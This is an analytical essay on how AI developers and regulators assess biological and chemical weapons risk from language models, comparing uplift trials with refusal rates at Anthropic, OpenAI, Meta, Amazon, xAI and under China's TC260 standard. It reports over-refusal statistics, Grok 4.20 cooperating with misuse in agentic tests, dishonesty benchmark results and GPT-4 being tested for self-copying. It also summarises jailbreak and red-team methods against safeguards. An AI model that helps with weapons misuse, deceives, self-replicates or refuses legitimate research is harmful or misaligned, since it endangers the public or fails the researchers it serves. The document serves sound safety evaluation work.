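Anthropic measured ability with both automated tasks and human exercises. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that the company counts as notable. On a test of whether it could design DNA that passes the safety screening used by DNA suppliers, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. In a harmless planning exercise, five biologists with doctorates worked with AI specialists for 16 hours on a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from those of the other biologists, which suggests the model made up for much of the difference in expertise. But every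 team had the model, so the exercise couldn't measure uplift directly.

Anthropic then compared the results with its two thresholds. It treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities, partly because the model was generally more capable than earlier ones it already treated that way. It placed the model below CB-2 because of weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch.

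The safeguards for CB-1 include filters that run during the conversation, controls on who is exempt from them, rewards for people who report weaknesses, quick fixes for new jailbreaks and protection against theft of the weights. Anthropic also restricted access to some dual-use biology, as it had for Mythos 5, even though it judged the model to be below CB-2. That was sensible because the judgement was uncertain, and waiting until a model had clearly crossed the threshold would leave no margin for error.

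The next step is to test how well the safeguards hold. The card gives much more detail on this for cyberattacks than for biology. In addition to Trajectory Labs' work, the company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker that tried to get answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. It obtained useful information for two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. Anthropic refers readers to its August Risk Report for its reasoning about biological safeguards.

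The published refusal rates can't fill this gap, because they average over many policy areas and are measured without the production filters. Neither the refusal score nor the ability score therefore measures how the finished product responds to a persistent person seeking help with a biological weapon.

Anthropic concludes that its safeguards make the catastrophic risk from CB-1 capabilities "low, but still not negligible." It gives no probability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that researchers still need better ways to relate that difficulty to overall risk.

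### What a 5% answer rate means

It is tempting to estimate the risk directly from the answer rate. If each request has the same independent chance q of getting an answer, the chance of at least one answer in n attempts is:

P(at least one answer) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a model answers 5% of requests, the chance that 14 attempts all fail is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%, so the chance of at least one answer is about 51%.

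| Attempts | Chance of at least one answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 45 | 90% |
| 90 | 99% |

A 95% refusal rate is therefore weak protection if people can keep trying freely. But the calculation assumes that attempts are independent, and real attempts aren't.

The 5% is an average over many prompts. Suppose a model always answers one prompt in 20 and always refuses the other 19. Its answer rate is 5%, but repeating a refused prompt 14 times will still not get an answer. Someone who picks a prompt at random and keeps repeating it has only a 5% chance of an answer. But the average greatly understates the chance of an answer on a poorly protected topic, such as the unnamed theme in BioTIER that most models answered freely.

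People also learn from refusals and change what they ask, which can make later attempts more likely to succeed. Account checks have the opposite effect, because repeated suspicious requests may lead a company to investigate or ban the user. Anthropic blocked users this way in the September cases that CBS News reported. A test that scores each reply separately can't measure the value of these checks. Gounder (2026) notes in *Anthropic report* that the company acted voluntarily and that no legal safeguards cover this kind of use.

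A successful attempt yields only one answer. Suppose a project needs 20 separate pieces of advice, and the user makes 14 independent attempts at each. The chance of getting all 20 is 0.512²⁰, or about one in 640,000. With 59 attempts at each, the chance rises to about 37%, but the user might have to send up to 1,180 forbidden requests, so the company should have many opportunities to notice.

The user would also need to recognise which answers were correct, obtain materials and do the physical work. A trained scientist who already has most of the necessary skills might need only one answer, so the same 5% could matter a great deal to them but very little to a beginner.

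### Measuring effort instead of answers

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes connecting the tests by measuring how long it takes to get past the safeguards. Its authors include researchers from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, and the UK's AI Security Institute.

A developer using this method would first have experts write a set of requests that represents the work an attacker would need help with. A red team then tries to get answers from the safeguarded model, and the developer records how many requests each member gets answered over time. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. This replaces a single answer rate with a curve that shows how much help an attacker gets for a given amount of effort.

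Account bans need separate treatment, because constantly banning the red team would leave its members less time to look for weaknesses. The developer instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second team tries to get new accounts to work out how large the penalty should be.

The results go into a model of risk:

Risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of serious attempts in a year and D is the expected damage from a successful attempt. The function f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend on an attempt, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The integral averages that chance over everyone who tries. Uplift is the risk with the safeguarded model minus the risk with no model.

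Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q)

Q is the number of requests a person would make per day without safeguards, so r requests take r/Q days. E(r) is the extra time needed to get past the safeguards for those requests. The equation means that users of the safeguarded model need this extra time to reach the same chance of success as users of the model without safeguards.

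Suppose, as an invented example, that a project needs 60 requests. A person using an unsafeguarded model can make two a day and finish in 30 days, and safeguards add another 30 days. Of 100 people who start in a year, 40 would continue for 30 days but only 10 for 60. Everyone who finishes the requests has a 5% chance of success, and everyone else fails. The unsafeguarded model then leads to two expected successes a year, and the safeguarded model to 0.5. If 0.2 would have occurred with no model, the safeguards reduce the uplift from 1.8 expected successes to 0.3.

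The safeguards in this example reduce the risk because most people give up, which a refusal rate doesn't measure, even though a sufficiently determined person can always get past them. But the result depends heavily on the guess about how many people would continue. If 30 people were willing to spend 60 days, the safeguarded model would lead to 1.5 expected successes instead of 0.5.

Clymer and colleagues also want developers to keep testing after release, because many more people will then be looking for weaknesses and may share what they find. In one of their simulations, a jailbreak that works on every request appears suddenly, and the risk takes three months to exceed the developer's limit. A developer that could repair its safeguards or restrict access within one month would have enough time. The three months result from example settings and aren't a prediction about any real model.

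They describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Uplift studies can inform the estimates of success, but experts still have to supply much of the rest, partly because, as Steph Guerra of RAND told the Financial Times, nobody can run a test in which a person makes a real weapon. The method is still better than reporting a refusal score and an ability score side by side and leaving readers to combine them, because it shows each assumption and lets critics change it.

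Its example covers only novices with less than $30,000 and assumes that an attempt takes at least two weeks. Clymer and colleagues warn that such a safety case is hard to justify for harms that need only a few requests. A trained scientist who lacks one piece of information might need only a few.

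## How did uplift testing reach developers that already tested refusals?

OpenAI and Anthropic came to uplift testing through specialists in weapons and biosecurity, whom they brought in before publicly committing to do so. The specialists first probed the models for dangerous answers, but this alone couldn't show whether the models helped more than a search engine would. Both companies wrote that comparison into their policies in late 2023. Meta and Amazon ran uplift studies later, after signing public commitments on safety testing.

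### Red teaming in 2022

In 2022, developers who red teamed language models were mostly looking for offensive or private text. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one DeepMind model to write half a million questions for a DeepMind chatbot. A classifier (a program trained to sort text) flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's answers as offensive. The team also looked for leaked training data, real phone numbers that the chatbot gave out as its own, and groups of people that it discussed in offensive ways. None of these tests concerned weapons. Perez and colleagues warned that a classifier for hate speech won't detect misinformation, so a red team can easily miss a kind of harm it didn't expect.

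At Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected 38,961 attempts by 324 crowdworkers to make an AI assistant say something harmful, which they described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. The crowdworkers chose their own topics. In a sample of 1,000 attempts, the most common topics were discrimination, hate speech and violence, while terrorism and organised crime were less common.

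The researchers interviewed several trust-and-safety professionals, mainly about protecting people who have to read disturbing material, and followed their advice on building a supportive community among the workers. They also used trust-and-safety industry guidelines on content moderation when drawing up a list of topics for labelling the attempts.

Some crowdworkers asked the model for bomb-making instructions, and Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure that those workers knew enough to judge the answers. They suggested asking specialist organisations to test the models instead. They had also asked participants to rate how actionable the model's replies were, but didn't report the ratings because they showed no clear pattern.

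Better judges would have solved only part of the problem, because the 2022 study had no baseline.

### GPT-4 and the search engine

In August 2022, seven months before it released GPT-4, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test the model. The system card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the work of more than 50 experts from fields including chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk, and trust and safety.

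OpenAI built automated tests for hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice, which measured how likely GPT-4 was to produce forbidden content when prompted for it. For nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, it relied on experts, who put a set of questions to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. The experts found that research with GPT-4 took less time, in some cases several hours less, with no loss of accuracy.

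OpenAI concluded that the main danger was the model's ability to find obscure public information and explain it to a non-expert. It thought the model would be most useful to people without formal scientific training. It also noted that a weapon requires more than information, and that the model's answers were often too vague to use or contained errors that could set an attacker back.

This was an early form of uplift testing because it had a baseline, but it is weak evidence of uplift. OpenAI didn't publish the number of questions or testers, and it described no random assignment. If the same person researched a question with both tools, what they learned from the first could have made the second look faster. The testers were also specialists, while OpenAI was mainly worried about non-specialists.

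Gaulkin (2023) reported that nobody had rigorously compared GPT-4's speed with that of other methods (*What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists). This doesn't necessarily contradict the system card, since a few testers could have compared them informally.

OpenAI seems to have given the comparison little weight. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), its report on a trial with 100 participants, cites the GPT-4 system card as evidence that models could supply dangerous information, but names RAND's trial as the only evidence on whether models improved on existing resources. In its own trial, OpenAI found no sign that GPT-4 saved participants time. But each task took only 20 to 30 minutes, so the trial could not have shown a saving of several hours.

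Gaulkin interviewed Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, a GPT-4 tester who studies how AI affects the risk of unintended conflict between countries. Kahn spent about ten hours with the model, mostly using a version without the safety measures. She looked for anything that made it "a lot more dangerous than, say, Google," and what she found didn't alarm her. She was already asking whether the model provided uplift, but she had to answer from her own judgement. Other testers had expertise in chemical weapons and in verifying nuclear warheads.

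OpenAI's credits for GPT-4 list one person, the research scientist Sarah Shoker, for red teaming on non-proliferation and national security. Trust and safety has its own entries, and three of the people listed there also worked on the safety and policy evaluations. Several trust-and-safety staff are also listed as adversarial testers. The credits suggest that weapons testing had a separate lead, but they don't show who proposed the testing.

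AI safety researchers also tested GPT-4 before release. The best-documented part of their work was by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, which tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. This part was not about weapons. OpenAI listed other AI safety researchers, such as Dan Hendrycks, among its outside testers but didn't give each person's task.

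### Anthropic and Gryphon Scientific

Anthropic turned to Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with long experience in biosecurity. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, Casagrande (2023) told a US Senate forum that his firm had been working with AI developers since February 2023 and that Anthropic had first approached the firm. The White House commitments came five months after that work began, so they can't be why Anthropic started, though the company may have expected governments to take an interest. In July 2023, Anthropic said it began the work because researchers had warned that models could develop capabilities relevant to national security and had called for someone to measure them.

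The project began with threat models, which describe what an attacker would need. The experts worked out which information was dangerous, how someone would have to combine it, and how accurate it would have to be. This already differed from refusal testing. Anthropic explained that causing harm often requires many accurate pieces of information, so a single harmful-sounding answer may matter little.

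Gryphon then wrote several dozen questions covering the whole path to a biological attack, and its staff asked each one at least ten times. The models often made mistakes, but they answered almost every question correctly at least once. Gryphon also tested versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier, and these did significantly worse. Casagrande inferred that mistakes would be less of an obstacle to misuse in the next generation of models.

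Biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours on the project over six months. They used a version of the model without the trust-and-safety monitoring and enforcement tools that Anthropic ran on its public product. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* lists trust and safety among six teams leading research on societal, safety and security risks, and says that specialists outside those teams led core parts of that research. This doesn't establish which team first proposed the biological testing, and trust and safety may have had a part in it.

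Gryphon and Anthropic both recognised that their results didn't answer the main question. Casagrande told the forum that red teaming couldn't show whether the knowledge was enough to enable an attack, or whether a model was a better source of it than a search engine or a library. Anthropic had made a similar point in July, when it said it should repeatedly measure the speed-up a model gives over a search engine. It already believed that its models could speed up an attacker compared with the internet alone, and thought the effect was probably small but growing quickly.

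RAND's trial, which Gryphon helped to run, supplied the missing comparison. Casagrande reported that teams with a model planned the operational side of an attack significantly better, with no significant difference on the scientific side. He called the result preliminary because the trial had few teams. RAND's final report, published the following month, found no significant difference in the plans' overall viability. Casagrande didn't name a funder for the trial in his statement.

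OpenAI also used Gryphon, whose specialists wrote the five tasks and the grading rubrics for OpenAI's trial. One of Gryphon's virologists scored the answers. OpenAI adopted the principle that risk "should be measured in terms of improvement over existing resources." Gryphon's involvement in all three projects is the clearest documented link between the early studies. Deloitte bought Gryphon in 2024, which probably explains why Deloitte supplied graders for one of Anthropic's later trials.

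Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* describes how the company later ran its own small controlled studies alongside further red teaming by biodefence experts. One of the studies found some uplift for novices using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the experts who red teamed the model reached mixed conclusions.

### From practice to commitment

Between 2023 and 2025, governments and companies turned this kind of testing into a series of written commitments.

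| Document | Date | Content on weapons testing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | Red teaming, including on how models could lower barriers to developing weapons | Voluntary, initially seven companies |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Stronger safeguards if a model substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks | Company policy |
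| US executive order on AI | October 2023 | Reports to the government on any red teaming about easier access to biological weapons | Binding until January 2025 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | CBRN risk levels based partly on improvement over existing resources | Company policy |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Published thresholds for severe risks, which each company sets | Voluntary, initially 16 companies |
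| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Assessment of CBRN risk, with human uplift studies among the listed methods | Voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act |

The White House wording implies a comparison, because a barrier can only be lower than something else. But the companies promised red teaming, and they could have kept that promise without a comparison group. The companies and the government also influenced each other. Anthropic was already testing its models for biological risk when, by its own account, it advocated for the commitments and joined them. The government was therefore asking other companies to do something Anthropic had started on its own.

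The executive order required developers of the largest models to report the results of any relevant red teaming they had done, but it didn't require them to run an uplift study. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The two company policies were more important for uplift testing because they defined risk relative to a baseline. OpenAI's framework rated a model "low" for CBRN risk if it was about as useful as a textbook or search engine, and "medium" if it gave experts a meaningful improvement over those resources. A developer can't apply these definitions using a refusal rate, but it can use expert judgement instead of running a trial.

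OpenAI presented its January 2024 trial as work under this framework, which was only six weeks old when the company published the results. The work of recruiting, vetting and testing 100 people had probably begun before the framework was published. The trial and the framework may well have been planned together, so the publication dates don't show that the framework led to the trial.

AI safety researchers had a clearer influence on these policies than on the early weapons tests. The Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, which later became METR, was arguing that developers should decide in advance which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. It published its case for such policies a week after Anthropic released one. Meanwhile, biosecurity specialists had written the tasks and rubrics developers needed to judge whether a model had reached a threshold for biological weapons.

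The Seoul commitments extended thresholds to more companies but didn't prescribe how to test for them. The EU code is the only one of the six documents that names human uplift studies as a method, and it still lets developers choose other methods if they suit the model and the risk. Meta declined to sign the code.

### Meta before and after the commitments

Meta published its paper on Llama 2, an open-weight model, three days before the White House announcement. More than 350 people had red teamed the model, including experts in cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights. Meta counted how many prompts per person per hour produced a reply that broke its rules. For one small model, the number fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining. This measure resembles an answer rate, but it also depends on the testers' skill and speed.

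The same paper reports that Meta tested specifically whether its models could help people produce nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Meta described the findings as marginal and said it had mitigated them. It gave no method, results or baseline, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests measured anything like uplift. But Meta was testing for weapons risk before it signed the commitments.

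By April 2024, Meta was measuring uplift explicitly. Its documentation for the first Llama 3 models described a test in which outside weapons experts compared the model's help with what people could achieve through web search. The full Llama 3 paper, published in July, described a larger test in which teams of two had six hours to write a fictional plan for a chemical or biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3 with web search, a collection of scientific papers and tools for running code. Some participants had no formal training, and others had moderate experience in science or operations.

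Experts graded the plans, and Meta found no significant uplift, either overall or when it analysed chemical and biological plans separately. It concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of adding to the threat from these weapons. Meta said it had used a preliminary study to choose a sufficient sample size, but it didn't publish the number of teams, so readers can't work out how large an effect the trial could have missed.

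| | Llama 2 paper, July 2023 | Llama 3 paper, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber | Chemical and biological, with separate cyber tests |
| Baseline reported for chemical and biological tests | None | The internet |
| Reported result for chemical and biological weapons | Marginal findings, mitigated | No significant uplift |

The reason Meta's approach changed is harder to establish. The White House commitments, the Anthropic and OpenAI policies and the first trials all appeared between the two papers, and any of them could have influenced the company. The Seoul commitments can't have started the change, because Meta had reported an uplift test a month earlier. Meta also had its own motive, because US officials were considering whether to restrict open-weight models. Users can remove such a model's refusals, so evidence that Llama 3 added little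 to what people could find online was a much better defence against restrictions than a high refusal rate. This explanation is plausible, but Meta didn't give it as the reason for the study.

### Amazon's route

Amazon signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments, and it published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in February 2025, the deadline for Seoul signatories to publish theirs. A model reaches the framework's CBRN threshold if its expert-level instruction would give a non-expert material uplift beyond what public research and tools offer, and would enable that person to reliably produce and deploy a weapon.

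The company's Nova Responsible AI team then had to turn that sentence into something measurable. Gupta and colleagues wrote a testable criterion for each requirement that developers' safety frameworks, including Amazon's, have in common.

| Requirement in the framework | How the study tested it |
|---|---|
| A non-expert user | Minimum and maximum levels of education for participants |
| Expert-level instruction | A standard based on an experienced teacher with a doctorate |
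| Material uplift | Plans made with the model compared with plans made using public tools |
| Reliable production and deployment | How often users would succeed |

This is good evidence that the framework shaped the study, but weaker evidence that the Seoul commitments did, because companies agreed to set thresholds and each chose its own content for them. By the time Amazon defined its threshold in terms of uplift, OpenAI and Anthropic had had policies that compared models with existing resources for more than a year. Amazon may simply have adopted what had become the usual approach.

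Amazon had used uplift testing before the large study published in July 2026. Its 2025 evaluation of an earlier model, Nova Premier, combined uplift studies with benchmarks and expert red teaming.

Like Anthropic and OpenAI before it, Amazon relied on outside specialists, but its specialists had expertise in terrorism as well as weapons science. Two of the study's co-authors, Gary Ackerman and Brandon Behlendorf of Nemesys Insights, are academics who research terrorism. Participants had to plan from the point of view of an invented attacker with a life history, a path to radicalisation and a motive. The study also covered practical steps, such as obtaining materials and evading security, which a test of scientific knowledge would leave out.

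Gupta and colleagues argue that red teaming is useful for discovering that a model can give dangerous help, but can't show whether the model systematically helps non-experts more than public tools do. Casagrande had made much the same argument to the Senate forum in 2023. This time, a company's responsible AI team made it, working with outside specialists.

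## What did developers and regulators do when they began with refusal rates?

xAI and the Chinese authorities both published numerical standards for refusals. For about ten months, xAI's criterion for releasing a model was that it answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries. China expects chatbots to refuse at least 95% of the questions in a forbidden set. xAI dropped its number in June 2026 and listed human uplift studies among the methods it may use, but its later account of Grok's biological safeguards reports no such study. China kept its number and dealt with weapons in separate guidance.

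RAND and OpenAI had published uplift trials before either standard appeared, so neither case can show what people would have done without knowing about uplift testing.

### From benchmark scores to an answer rate

xAI's first framework was about ability. The company had signed the Seoul commitments, and in February 2025, when signatories' frameworks were due, xAI published a draft with example limits on six benchmark scores. Four of the benchmarks covered biology. The table compares those limits with the scores in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published 14 months later.

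| Benchmark | Example limit | Reference score in the draft | Grok 4.20 before safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 22.1% (expert virologists) | 54% |
| WMDP-Bio, on hazardous knowledge | 65% | 82.2% (GPT-4) | 91% |
| ProtocolQA, on faulty lab procedures | 50% | 79% (human experts) | 79% |
| BioLP-bench, on faulty lab procedures | 20% | 38.4% (average expert) | Not reported |

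Under the draft, safeguards would be adequate only if Grok's scores stayed within the limits. xAI didn't specify whether it would test Grok with its safeguards on. Grok 4.20, tested without them, exceeds all three limits for which it has a score. If the safeguards were on, a model could meet the limits by refusing to answer, and the benchmarks would then partly measure refusals.

xAI promised in its draft to publish an update within three months, but took six. In the August 2025 update, xAI (2025) kept most of the benchmarks, removed their limits and adopted the 1-in-20 criterion. The company had built a set of benign and restricted queries with SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind BioTIER. It limited how often a model could answer the restricted queries but not how often it could refuse the benign ones, so a model that refused everything would have met the criterion.

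The next two versions followed new outside rules.

| Version | Published measure for biology and chemistry | Related outside rule |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | Example limits on benchmark scores | Seoul commitments |
| August 2025 | Answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted queries | None cited |
| December 2025 | Answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted queries | California's frontier AI law |
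| June 2026 | No number | EU Code of Practice |

In December, xAI (2025) revised its framework, stated that it complied with California's law, and changed the definition of a catastrophe. The August framework had focused on events with more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The new one used the law's definition, which covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people and specifically includes expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. xAI kept the answer-rate criterion word for word, so it evidently didn't think the law required a different measure.

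The EU code had a more visible effect. In the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) cites the code and lists methods that its evaluations "may include", among them question sets, red teaming and human uplift studies. This wording doesn't commit xAI to running an uplift study. The framework also drops the 1-in-20 figure, gives no numbers for the risk tiers and safety margins it mentions, and changes xAI's earlier statement that it "utilizes" public benchmarks to "may utilize".

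The code thus seems to have broadened the range of methods xAI recognises, while the company's public standard became harder to check. Outsiders could have asked whether Grok answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, but they cannot tell whether a model falls within tiers that xAI has not published.

### Why xAI relied on safeguards

xAI didn't claim that Grok lacked dangerous biological knowledge. In the August framework, the company accepted that advanced models without safeguards could make it easier to develop CBRN weapons. It planned to identify the steps where an attacker would need the most help and stop the model from assisting with them. It named five such steps, from planning to laboratory methods, and credited SecureBio, RAND, the US standards agency NIST and the Engineering Biology Research Consortium with helping to identify them. Filters would watch conversations for these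 topics and return a brief refusal.

This approach is more careful than an ordinary refusal test. Specialists chose the restricted topics by working out what an attacker would need, much as Gryphon Scientific had done for Anthropic. xAI also allowed answers to some restricted requests if the information was easy to find, for instance through an internet search. That exception uses the same comparison as an uplift study, but xAI applied it to individual pieces of information and didn't measure what people could do with them.

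xAI gave a second reason, which concerned monitoring. On a social media platform, users see harmful posts and report them. Most conversations with a chatbot are private, so a company can't rely on other users to notice misuse. xAI also argued that safeguards on each conversation would remain necessary even as its models became better at recognising bad actors.

If a company assumes its model is dangerous, it can reasonably focus on safeguards instead of measuring the danger precisely. Anthropic does something similar for known biological and chemical weapons. But an uplift estimate would help xAI decide how strong the safeguards need to be, since an answer rate of 1 in 20 matters little if the model adds almost nothing to an internet search.

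xAI concluded that its models did not substantially increase the likelihood of radiological or nuclear misuse, because it was reasonably confident they had not learned secret nuclear information and because governments guard the materials. Its framework cites "assessments to date" but gives no results. Amazon's later study found material uplift only in radiological planning. Amazon tested a different model, so its finding doesn't refute xAI's conclusion, but it is a good reason for xAI to publish its assessments.

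### Objections to the 1-in-20 criterion

Zach Stein-Perlman, who assesses AI companies' safety plans, criticised the August framework about two weeks after it appeared. He accepted that xAI didn't need capability thresholds for biology and chemistry if it was relying on safeguards, but he objected that the criterion didn't show whether the safeguards worked.

xAI hadn't specified whether the limit applied to plain requests only or also to jailbreaks. Even if it covered jailbreaks, Stein-Perlman argued, a low answer rate on a fixed set of queries would reveal little about persistent users. Someone who finds one jailbreak that works on everything can use it every time, however many other jailbreaks fail. He wanted xAI to have people attack the safeguards, and to have a plan for noticing successful attacks and responding quickly.

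xAI had reported that Grok 4 answered 0% or 1% of harmful queries, even when testers used jailbreaks. According to Stein-Perlman, the model still complied with a plain request for nerve-agent instructions about a week after xAI published those figures, though it had stopped by the time he wrote. One request can't establish an answer rate, but this one was so obviously forbidden that the failure suggests xAI's test set or test conditions differed from ordinary use.

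xAI didn't report whether Grok 4 met the 1-in-20 limit. The company also had trouble with another criterion in the same framework, which required a dishonesty rate below 50% on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, explaining that the model was less capable and that few people would use it as a general assistant. The explanation may be reasonable, but the framework contained no such exception. If xAI could set aside one release criterion so soon, outsiders had little reason to treat the other as binding.

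Stein-Perlman considered misuse through a company's own product a relatively small problem, partly because attackers may have other models to use, and he criticized xAI's plans for preventing loss of control most harshly. His points about the answer rate are still persuasive, but they are arguments for testing safeguards better, and xAI could address them all without measuring uplift.

### What xAI reports about Grok

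The Grok 4.20 model card, published while the 1-in-20 criterion was in force, contains both refusal results and ability scores. The main refusal test used several thousand forbidden requests in six languages, and a second model judged whether Grok had helped.

| Test of Grok 4.20 (single-agent mode) | Share of forbidden requests or tasks it helped with |
|---|---|
| Direct requests | 0% |
| Requests with a jailbreak in the user's message | 1% |
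| Requests with a jailbreak in the standing instructions | 0% |
| Malicious multi-step tasks, such as fraud and cybercrime | 30% |

These figures cover xAI's whole safety policy, so they don't show whether Grok met the company's numerical release criterion for restricted biology and chemistry queries. For those queries, xAI published no figure in the released model's card and reports only that its input filter refuses "almost all" direct requests.

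A separate audit in the card also makes the zeros in the table less reassuring. Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse 18% of the time when an automated tester placed it in scenarios where it could act as an agent. When the standing instructions encouraged misuse, the rate was 32%, twice Grok 4's rate under the same conditions. xAI attributes the increase to the model being better at following instructions.

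SecureBio's own published test, BioTIER, produced a very different result from "almost all". Grok 4.20 answered about 20% of the restricted prompts in the first round and 32% in July 2026, both well above 1 in 20. This doesn't prove that xAI broke its rule, because the company's query set is private and may be quite different. But xAI had worked on that set with BioTIER's designers, and a gap this large makes the missing figure more important.

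Grok 4.20 beat the human baseline in chemistry as well as virology, scoring 0.90 on a chemistry knowledge test where people scored 0.43. xAI says its benchmarks cover abilities involved in human uplift, such as troubleshooting failed experiments. It added filters in response to the scores, which was a sensible precaution, but the model card contains no human uplift study. The card concludes that Grok 4.20 doesn't pose significantly more risk than earlier models, but that conclusion doesn't compare the model with internet access alone.

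xAI also contradicts its own table in one description. It describes Grok as scoring below the human baseline on questions about cloning, but the table gives Grok 0.67 and people 0.60. The error makes the model seem slightly less capable than it was.

By September 2026, xAI was emphasising how well its newest model chose what to refuse. *Biosecurity at the frontier* (xAI, 2026) reports LatchBio's results for Grok 4.6 on BioSecBench-Refusal, the test that hides hazards in attached data. Grok refused 59.2% of the concealed hazards and completed 64.8% of the routine tasks, the only model tested to exceed 50% on both. If it refused every routine task it didn't complete, its Youden's J would be about 0.24. That is a good result on a test where most configurations had refused routine work more often than hazards, but Grok still failed to refuse about two in five hazards.

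xAI treats the risk from refusing useful biological work as "equally serious" as the risk of aiding malicious use, because over-refusal could slow down researchers who are trying to detect an outbreak. The concern is legitimate, but the two risks are equal only if the harm from all the mistaken refusals together matches the harm from all the mistaken answers. Estimating the second quantity requires knowing how much the answers help attackers, and xAI reports no trial that measures it.

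xAI's experience is good evidence that knowing about uplift testing doesn't lead a company to do it. RAND, one of the organisations that helped choose the restricted steps, had itself run an uplift trial. xAI may have considered a trial unnecessary because it already assumed that Grok was dangerous, or it may have lacked the staff. Stein-Perlman noted that the company had only a few people working on safety. Its documents don't settle which explanation is right.

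### China's refusal quotas

China's quotas come from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. TC260 published *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (TC260-003) on 29 February 2024, about a month after RAND and OpenAI reported their trials. The document supports China's rules for chatbots and similar services offered to the public. Companies that have to register such a service with the authorities must assess it against the document and submit a report signed by the people responsible, including the company's legal representative.

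For the refusal test, a company builds two sets of questions and updates them at least once a month.

| | Questions the model should refuse | Questions the model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size of the set | 500 | 500 |
| Topics | At least 17 listed risks | China's political system, culture and history, as well as gender, age, health and other subjects |
| Minimum number per topic | 20 | 20 |
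| Minimum random sample | 300 | 300 |
| Required refusal rate | At least 95% | At most 5% |

The limit on over-refusal prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse every sensitive question. A model that just meets both limits has a J of 0.90. The highest J in RefusalBench was 0.787 when the researchers expected models to refuse the dual-use protein prompts. The Chinese quotas may be easier to meet because companies write their own questions and the document requires refusals only for questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal or harmful content.

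The 17 risks are mainly political and social. They include inciting subversion, promoting terrorism or violence, spreading false information, and several kinds of discrimination. Helping someone make a weapon is not on the list, though a company could put questions about it under terrorism or the general heading for illegal content.

Even then, the quota would be a poor test of weapons safeguards. Suppose a company includes 20 weapons questions in a set of 500, and its model answers all 20 and refuses the rest. Its refusal rate on the whole set is 96%. A random sample of 300 would contain about 12 of the weapons questions, and the model would usually pass despite having no safeguards on that topic.

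In the general provisions of its document, TC260 tells companies to pay close attention to the risk that people could use generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It also warns about AI that might deceive people or copy itself, but the document sets no test for any of these dangers.

The 2024 document also says a company must act, for example by suspending service, when a user enters illegal or harmful content three times in a row or five times in a day. Even if a model rarely answers harmful requests, repeated attempts can make it likely to answer at least one. The rule could protect against a persistent attacker better than a small improvement in the refusal rate, as long as the company recognises the requests and the user can't easily open another account.

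The current version is a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps the 95% and 5% figures, the minimum sizes of the question sets and the samples of 300. The figures now appear as expected results in an appendix of reference methods, while the main text simply instructs companies to refuse specified kinds of question and answer all others. The standard lets each company decide how many violations lead to a suspension.

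The warning about biological and chemical weapons was already missing from the May 2024 draft archived as AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), and it was not restored in the final requirements or the list of 31 risks. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the final standard, questions how enforceable the standard's stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so intensely and update their models so quickly.

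Tests by outside researchers suggest that the quotas have little effect on which biology requests models refuse. DeepSeek helped draft the national standard, yet DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 5.6% of BioTIER's restricted prompts. But Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of RefusalBench's benign protein-design requests. Neither result shows that a company broke the Chinese rules, which apply to public services in China and involve different questions. The researchers may also have tested the models without the services' filters.

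### Weapons in later Chinese guidance

The final service standard no longer mentioned weapons, but TC260 addressed them in broader guidance. Its AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 called on companies to keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training, according to DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024). Unlike a refusal quota, this measure aims to limit what a model is able to do. It could be particularly useful for open-weight models, since a user can't restore missing knowledge just by removing the refusals.

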